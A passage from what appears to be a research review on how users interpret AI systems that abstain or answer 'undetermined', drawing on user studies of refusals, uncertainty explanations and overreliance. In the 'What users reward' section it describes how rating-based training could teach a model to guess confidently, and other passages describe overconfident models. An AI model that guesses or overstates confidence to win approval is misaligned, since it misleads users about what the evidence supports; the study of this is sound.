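A user who reads "undetermined" could take it as a hint that the claim is probably true, as a failure of the system or as a fact about the evidence. The clearest accounts come from interviews in *Learning from AVA* (2026) with users of an AI tool for policy and development research that says "I don't know" when it lacks support for an answer. One user called this "half of the answer" because it was useful to learn that the evidence was missing. Another valued the tool's honesty. A third treated the response as a failure and said that if the tool kept giving it, "I'm just going to go and use Google." These users were doing research, so they may find it more useful than most chatbot users would to know that evidence is missing.

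A stated reason can make an abstention more acceptable. Nahar and colleagues showed some people refusals with no reason and others refusals that said the system had found too little relevant information or conflicting information. Among people who saw two refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Among people who saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Which reason the system gave made no difference. Even with reasons, people who saw two refusals were slightly less satisfied across all 18 responses than people who saw none (3.21 versus 3.38).

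People can be more satisfied with an answer without understanding it better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an AI adviser's low certainty made people less confident in their decisions, but explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the system. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 both with and without the explanation.

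Some ways of softening an abstention could make it more misleading. One AVA user suggested replacing "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this". That sounds friendlier, but if no evidence exists, it wrongly implies that the gap is a temporary fault of the tool and encourages the user to come back later. Another suggestion was to direct users to somewhere that might have the answer, which would be more useful if such a place exists.

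The main Scottish finding was that 70 per cent of people linked not proven with a belief in guilt. Users might similarly take a chatbot's "undetermined" about an allegation as a sign that it is probably true. They would have some reason to do so if the chatbot readily called baseless allegations false, because "undetermined" would then be evidence that this one had some basis. None of these studies tested this by asking users how likely they thought a claim was after reading that answer.

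Researchers could easily run such an experiment by showing people the same allegation with "undetermined", "I don't know" or no response, and asking them to estimate the chance that it is true. They could then add a sentence saying that the answer does not favour either side. This disclaimer might not work, because the judge's direction in Scotland corrected a belief about consequences but left the suggestion of guilt in place. There is also no AI counterpart to Munro's interviews. The studies questioned people who read the answers, none of whom had made or faced an accusation that an AI system left undecided.

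### What users reward

Users' preference for definite answers matters because developers train models partly on people's ratings of responses. In the experiment by Nahar's team, users rated wrong answers 3.0 and refusals 1.4. Training on such ratings would favour guessing over abstaining, even if the guess were certain to be wrong. A model would learn to guess, much as it would from tests that give no credit for abstaining.

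People's ratings of the whole system, by contrast, hardly changed when it refused some questions. A company that surveys people at the end of a session may therefore conclude that abstaining does almost no harm, while one that compares individual responses may conclude that users dislike it. Neither measure shows whether people keep using a system that abstains. The experiment took about 17 minutes, and people who say they intend to use a system again may not do so.

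*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in other languages as well as in English. Microsoft offers designers phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." as one way to discourage overreliance on AI, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's users.

A system that always answers can also make its users less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for its advice or it appeared on the screen automatically. They were right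 about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident.

Accuracy was low partly because the experiments were designed so that the AI's advice was always wrong. It is more worrying that people gave up saying "I don't know", an option that had been protecting them. An AI system that abstained on such questions might preserve that option, but these experiments did not include one. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones led them to seek and follow the AI's advice less and to decline to answer more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI to ask.
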